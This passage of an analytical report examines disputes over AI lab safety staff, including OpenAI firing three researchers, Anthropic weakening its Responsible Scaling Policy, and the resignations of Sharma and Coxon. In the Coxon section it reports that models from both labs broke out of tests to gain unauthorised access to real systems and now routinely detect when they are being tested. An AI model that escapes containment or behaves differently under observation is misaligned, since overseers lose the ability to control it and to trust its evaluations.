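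Even 8 is probably too high in the second case, because two of the three worked on the same investigation and colleagues tend to share opinions. If the three count as one observation, the ratio falls to 2. People whose job is to talk to outside experts may also be more willing than others to speak in public, which would lower the ratio further. Someone with a staff list could find the real share in a few hours.

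### What would settle it

The first evidence to examine is the policy text, with its dates. OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the letter says they were still being written. Both can't be true of the same rule on the same day, so the relevant version is the one in force when each person acted, including anything it said about METR.

The communications would then show whether anyone crossed the line. Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because the request to IT and the confession within minutes should both have timestamps. Balesni's account depends on what OpenAI's directors and executives knew, since the letter says they supported his work and that he checked in with his managers throughout. METR could also say whether it received anything it shouldn't have, if its agreement with OpenAI allows it.

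But a real violation would not rule out retaliation, because a company can enforce a rule only against its critics. Checking for that would require knowing how OpenAI treated other employees who overshared or opened the wrong email. If it only warned them, the rule was probably not the whole reason it fired these three, but if it fired them just as quickly, its account becomes much stronger.

The published comparisons are poor. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in 2024 over an alleged leak. By his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had warned in a memo that the company needed to protect its models and secrets from espionage, and he received an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board after a major security incident. He says that before firing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and the Superalignment team's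 loyalty to the company. If so, his opinions mattered to the people who dismissed him.

Ryan Beiermeister's case is less comparable. Tech Brew, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI fired the safety executive in early January 2026 over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The stated reason for her firing is unrelated to information policy, and her earlier objections don't show that the allegation is false. Reporters also notice when a company fires a critic but rarely cover the firing of someone who leaked a product plan and had no opinions on safety, so the published cases would look like a pattern even if OpenAI treated everyone alike.

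By 23 October the two accounts had hardly changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported OpenAI's charge of rule-breaking and the researchers' reply that the work was part of their jobs. OpenAI may be keeping quiet to protect employees' privacy, because it could be sued, or because it can't describe the information without disclosing it. None of those reasons would prevent a confidential review. The letter's addressees included the company's Safety and Security Committee, which could ask to see the policies, the messages and the earlier cases without publishing them.

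## Anthropic in 2026: a weakened safety policy and two resignations

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders to keep agreements about safety. Their own company's most important safety commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, which set out what Anthropic had to do before training or releasing more dangerous models. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a less binding version. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had resigned two weeks earlier. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

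### What the old policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, rested on if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon needed ASL-3, which included strong protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it.

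The strictest rule concerned training. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it at once, the company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would delete the model's weights. In the meantime it would "pause training" of any model at least as capable, and it promised to warn its staff that such pauses might happen.

The policy also let Anthropic relax its commitments in two ways. In a footnote, the company wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable protections and so endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing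 the company. Anthropic had to publish the new version before it took effect.

Most people understood the policy more simply. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said it meant that if Anthropic thought its tools had outrun its ability to control them, "they would stop building them". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), likewise describes a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Both summarize the main text fairly but leave out the footnote.

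### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic writes that it will argue for them but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
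|---|---|---|
| A model is ahead of its safeguards | Pause training until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| A rival is careless | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but had to admit the risk and lobby for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain why and get the approval of the board and the trust |
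| Safeguards for more capable models | Define them before training a model that needs them | Publish goals and grade its own progress |
| Reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Staff who criticise the company | No non-disparagement terms that would discourage safety complaints | The same |

The remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must also delay if that is necessary to match its competitors, when it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make a strong case that they have contained the risk.

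That leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic has four close rivals, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to make that case. The probability that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. So even with fairly responsible rivals, the promise would probably not apply.

### Anthropic's reasons

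Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The company had also hoped that governments would act as models crossed the thresholds, but they had mostly turned to competitiveness and growth instead.

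The remaining reason was that Anthropic might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

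The difficulty of the safeguards isn't enough to justify the change, because the old policy was designed to make a company stop if it couldn't meet the standard. Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would do harm, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Anthropic had known about this problem for years, and the footnote dealt with it. In the new policy, Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

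A better argument for the change is that it makes honesty easier. Under the old rules, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Finding that it had could have halted the company's main business, so they had a strong reason to find that it hadn't. Without that penalty, they can more easily write that a model is dangerous. Anthropic now promises to say so even where it thinks the model adds little to the risk from other companies, though it can then carry on with its business.

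### Kept, revised or broken

Anthropic kept the part of the policy that had come due. It put ASL-3 safeguards in place for the relevant models in May 2025, and in the new version it commits to maintaining or improving them. The promise to pause counts as revised because Anthropic withdrew it openly and explained why. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge, not that it had broken it.

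Two details complicate this. First, version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 took effect the day it was announced, and its text allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date. The difference may be only a few hours, but it left outsiders no time to object. Second, the old policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If, before 24 February, the company had trained a model that it couldn't show to be below the next threshold, and had not added the next set of safeguards, it would have broken that policy while it was still in force. Anthropic writes that in uncertain cases it added the safeguards as a precaution. Readers can check this against its capability reports from those months.

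Even so, calling the change a revision may be too kind. A promise to pause matters only when a pause would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that happened, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept its word. People who joined because of the policy lost something even though the company told them about the change. By the tests that separate a promise from a hiring premise, they have a fairly good case that the policy was a promise, because it was official and specific and some of them may have turned down other jobs because of it.

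Their case would be stronger if the company had recruited them on the old policy after deciding to abandon it. Some people at Anthropic had been pushing for the change for about a year, so anyone who joined in late 2025 could have read a public policy that colleagues were already working to replace. That is less serious than OpenAI's October 2024 agreement with investors to convert, because a proposal that the board has not approved may never be adopted. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records a fourth on 8 July.

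### Sharma's letter

Sharma resigned on 9 February, the same day as Zoë Hitzig at OpenAI, and posted a letter. Tech Brew quotes its warning that "the world is in peril" from "interconnected crises", of which AI is only one. Sharma also wrote of constantly feeling "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

None of these reasons is a specific broken promise. The remark about pressure could be a polite reference to commerce, but it could equally describe the strain of working on a frightening problem at a fast-growing company. Mission mismatch doesn't fit especially well either, because constant pressure is not obviously a change in the organisation's purpose. Sharma's plans suggest a simpler reason, a wish to leave the industry and read poetry. If so, a larger team or a slower release schedule at Anthropic would not have helped much.

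The timing is suspicious because Anthropic weakened the RSP fifteen days after Sharma resigned, and a senior safety researcher might well have known the change was coming. If the new policy was the reason, though, it is odd that Sharma wrote two pages about values and pressure and gave so little sign of it. Confidentiality might explain the omission, since the policy was not yet public on 9 February, but Sharma could have objected once it was.

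At Anthropic, a former employee's silence about a breach is also stronger evidence that none occurred than it was at OpenAI before May 2024, because both versions of the RSP rule out non-disparagement terms that would discourage former employees from raising safety concerns. Using the invented figures given earlier for people who are free to speak, one leaver's silence lowers the probability of a broken promise from 50 per cent to about 23 per cent. That probably overstates the effect here, because a former employee who still holds shares has a reason to be discreet even without a contract, and sometimes a person can honestly report only vague unease.

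The unease extended to staff who stayed. Tech Brew reported that in the same week, an Anthropic researcher told The New Yorker that they often wondered whether "maybe we should just stop". If many staff feel this way and only a few resign, the feeling alone can't explain much about why a particular person left.

### Coxon and the race

Coxon's resignation, on 8 September, drew far more attention. After three years of research on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

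By this report's definition Coxon was not one of the safety staff, and he was about as late a joiner as anyone could be. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. (paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a claim that he joined in July, which would make it two.) On his own account, the order of events was roughly this:

- 24 February: Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause unilaterally.
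- About May: Coxon arrives from OpenAI.
- June: Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing.
- July: more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs sign a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.
- Summer: OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models have broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.
- 8 September: Coxon resigns.

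Both labs had been selling products for years when he worked there, so he can't have resigned because a research institute had become a business. He can't have joined Anthropic because of its old promise to pause either, unless he hadn't heard about the change. The evidence of danger, however, did change during his four months. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), both companies paused some evaluations after the summer's incidents while they added monitoring. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. He said that the resulting difficulty in monitoring them, combined with the pressure to win, had brought him to breaking point.

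His charge also differs from a complaint about broken promises. A lab could keep every commitment and still be racing, and Anthropic's founders had always argued that careful people should build the technology before careless ones do. Coxon understood that argument and rejected it. His case doesn't quite fit mission mismatch as defined here, because Anthropic already had the purpose he objected to when it hired him. Probably no lab could have kept him, because he had already tried the one that took the danger more seriously, and his proposed remedies included a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which no single employer could have given him.

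He came closest to alleging misconduct in a forecast based on incentives, like Hitzig's warning about advertising. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

His answer is mild evidence in Anthropic's favour. Suppose someone in his position had a one-in-four chance of noticing a broken promise within four months, if there was one. His statement that he had seen no compromise would lower a 50 per cent suspicion of a broken promise to about 43 per cent. The effect is small because he was new and worked on training models, so he would have seen little of how the company applied its safety policy.

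Coxon's sincerity is easier to judge than his access. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short of that. At the time, Nolan was reporting that Anthropic hoped to list as early as mid-October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. The top earners Kim describes, by contrast, seemed to delay leaving until they could keep their shares. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but he would have been an unlikely advocate for it because he had described its staff as the ones who didn't grasp the stakes.

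According to paddo, sceptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared. That shows planning, which is normal for someone who wants to be heard and doesn't affect whether the claims are true.

### The colleagues who stayed

Within a day, senior people at Anthropic had publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

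Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to paddo, Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

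Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people inside Anthropic hold these fears, that nobody there has solved the problem, and that competition keeps them building. Hubinger did not accept that the company was acting irresponsibly, and Marks's explanation of the race applied to AI developers in general. Neither alleged that Anthropic had broken a commitment. The phrase "broadly accurate" is too vague to be strong evidence of agreement with all of Coxon's thread, including the charge of irresponsibility, though it could be read that way.

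Their statements are good evidence about the danger from AI, because they were speaking against their employer's commercial interest while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But they are almost no evidence about whether Anthropic kept its promises, because alignment researchers would be just as worried at a lab that had kept its word, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Hubinger's estimate is also not extreme for the field. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked about losing control of advanced AI.

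Hubinger's estimate does show what Anthropic gave up in February. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised not to train dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A forecast about all AI over ten years is weak evidence about any one model, so his remark would not have triggered a pause. But colleagues could have asked how the company would keep that promise with its next models. Under the new policy, Anthropic can answer that it will disclose the risk and compare itself with its competitors.

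In its official response, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo. Dario Amodei went further in an essay that paddo dates to 12 September, arguing that labs should pace the most advanced development, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. A day later he told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on much more than they disagreed on.

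Paddo reads Amodei's agreement as a way of keeping control while conceding the danger. That may be unfair to Amodei's motives, but it identifies the disagreement correctly. Amodei thinks a careful company does more good by staying at the front, while Coxon thinks this belief, shared by several companies, drives the race. Who is right depends partly on what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. A pause would gain little time if they are only months behind and would carry on regardless, but it could gain much more if they are racing largely because Anthropic is.

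Nolan reports that both companies took steps this summer to pause training while they investigated the incidents, so a lab can stop for a while without a rule requiring it. But both were said to be working on more powerful models, and OpenAI began training a new one on 28 August.

### The listing as a test

Anthropic's move to the stock market could help distinguish between these explanations. Bernstein's study gives reason to expect some researchers to leave after a listing even if the company breaks no promise, but the effect would take a long time to see. SignalFire's retention data imply that Anthropic has been losing about 11 per cent of its staff a year. At that rate, a safety team of 100 would lose about one person a month, so one or two exits in the first few weeks would not be evidence of such an effect.

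A full year may not be enough either. If the 18 per cent rise in inventors' departures in Bernstein's study is a relative increase, it would raise the yearly rate from 11 per cent to 13, which means two extra departures in a team of 100. Chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about three. The team would need about a thousand members before an increase of two percentage points stood out clearly.

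The timing of exits and the reasons people give will therefore be more useful than the number. Companies that list usually bar staff from selling shares for some months, commonly 180 days. A wave of exits across every department when that period ended would suggest that people were leaving because they could afford to. If mismatch were the cause, researchers would leave in greater numbers than sales staff, especially researchers who had joined before 2023, and they would talk about what the company now works on. Objections like Coxon's don't depend on the listing and would be more likely to follow another incident like the summer's.

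A broken commitment would be easier to recognise than before, because some of the promises in the new RSP have deadlines. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If it decides that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks than its public ones, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk assessment within 30 days of that decision. Anyone could check a departing employee's claim that Anthropic had missed one of these deadlines. Anthropic says the goals in its safety roadmap are not hard commitments, so it would not break a promise by missing one and saying so, though the researcher working towards that goal may still decide to leave.
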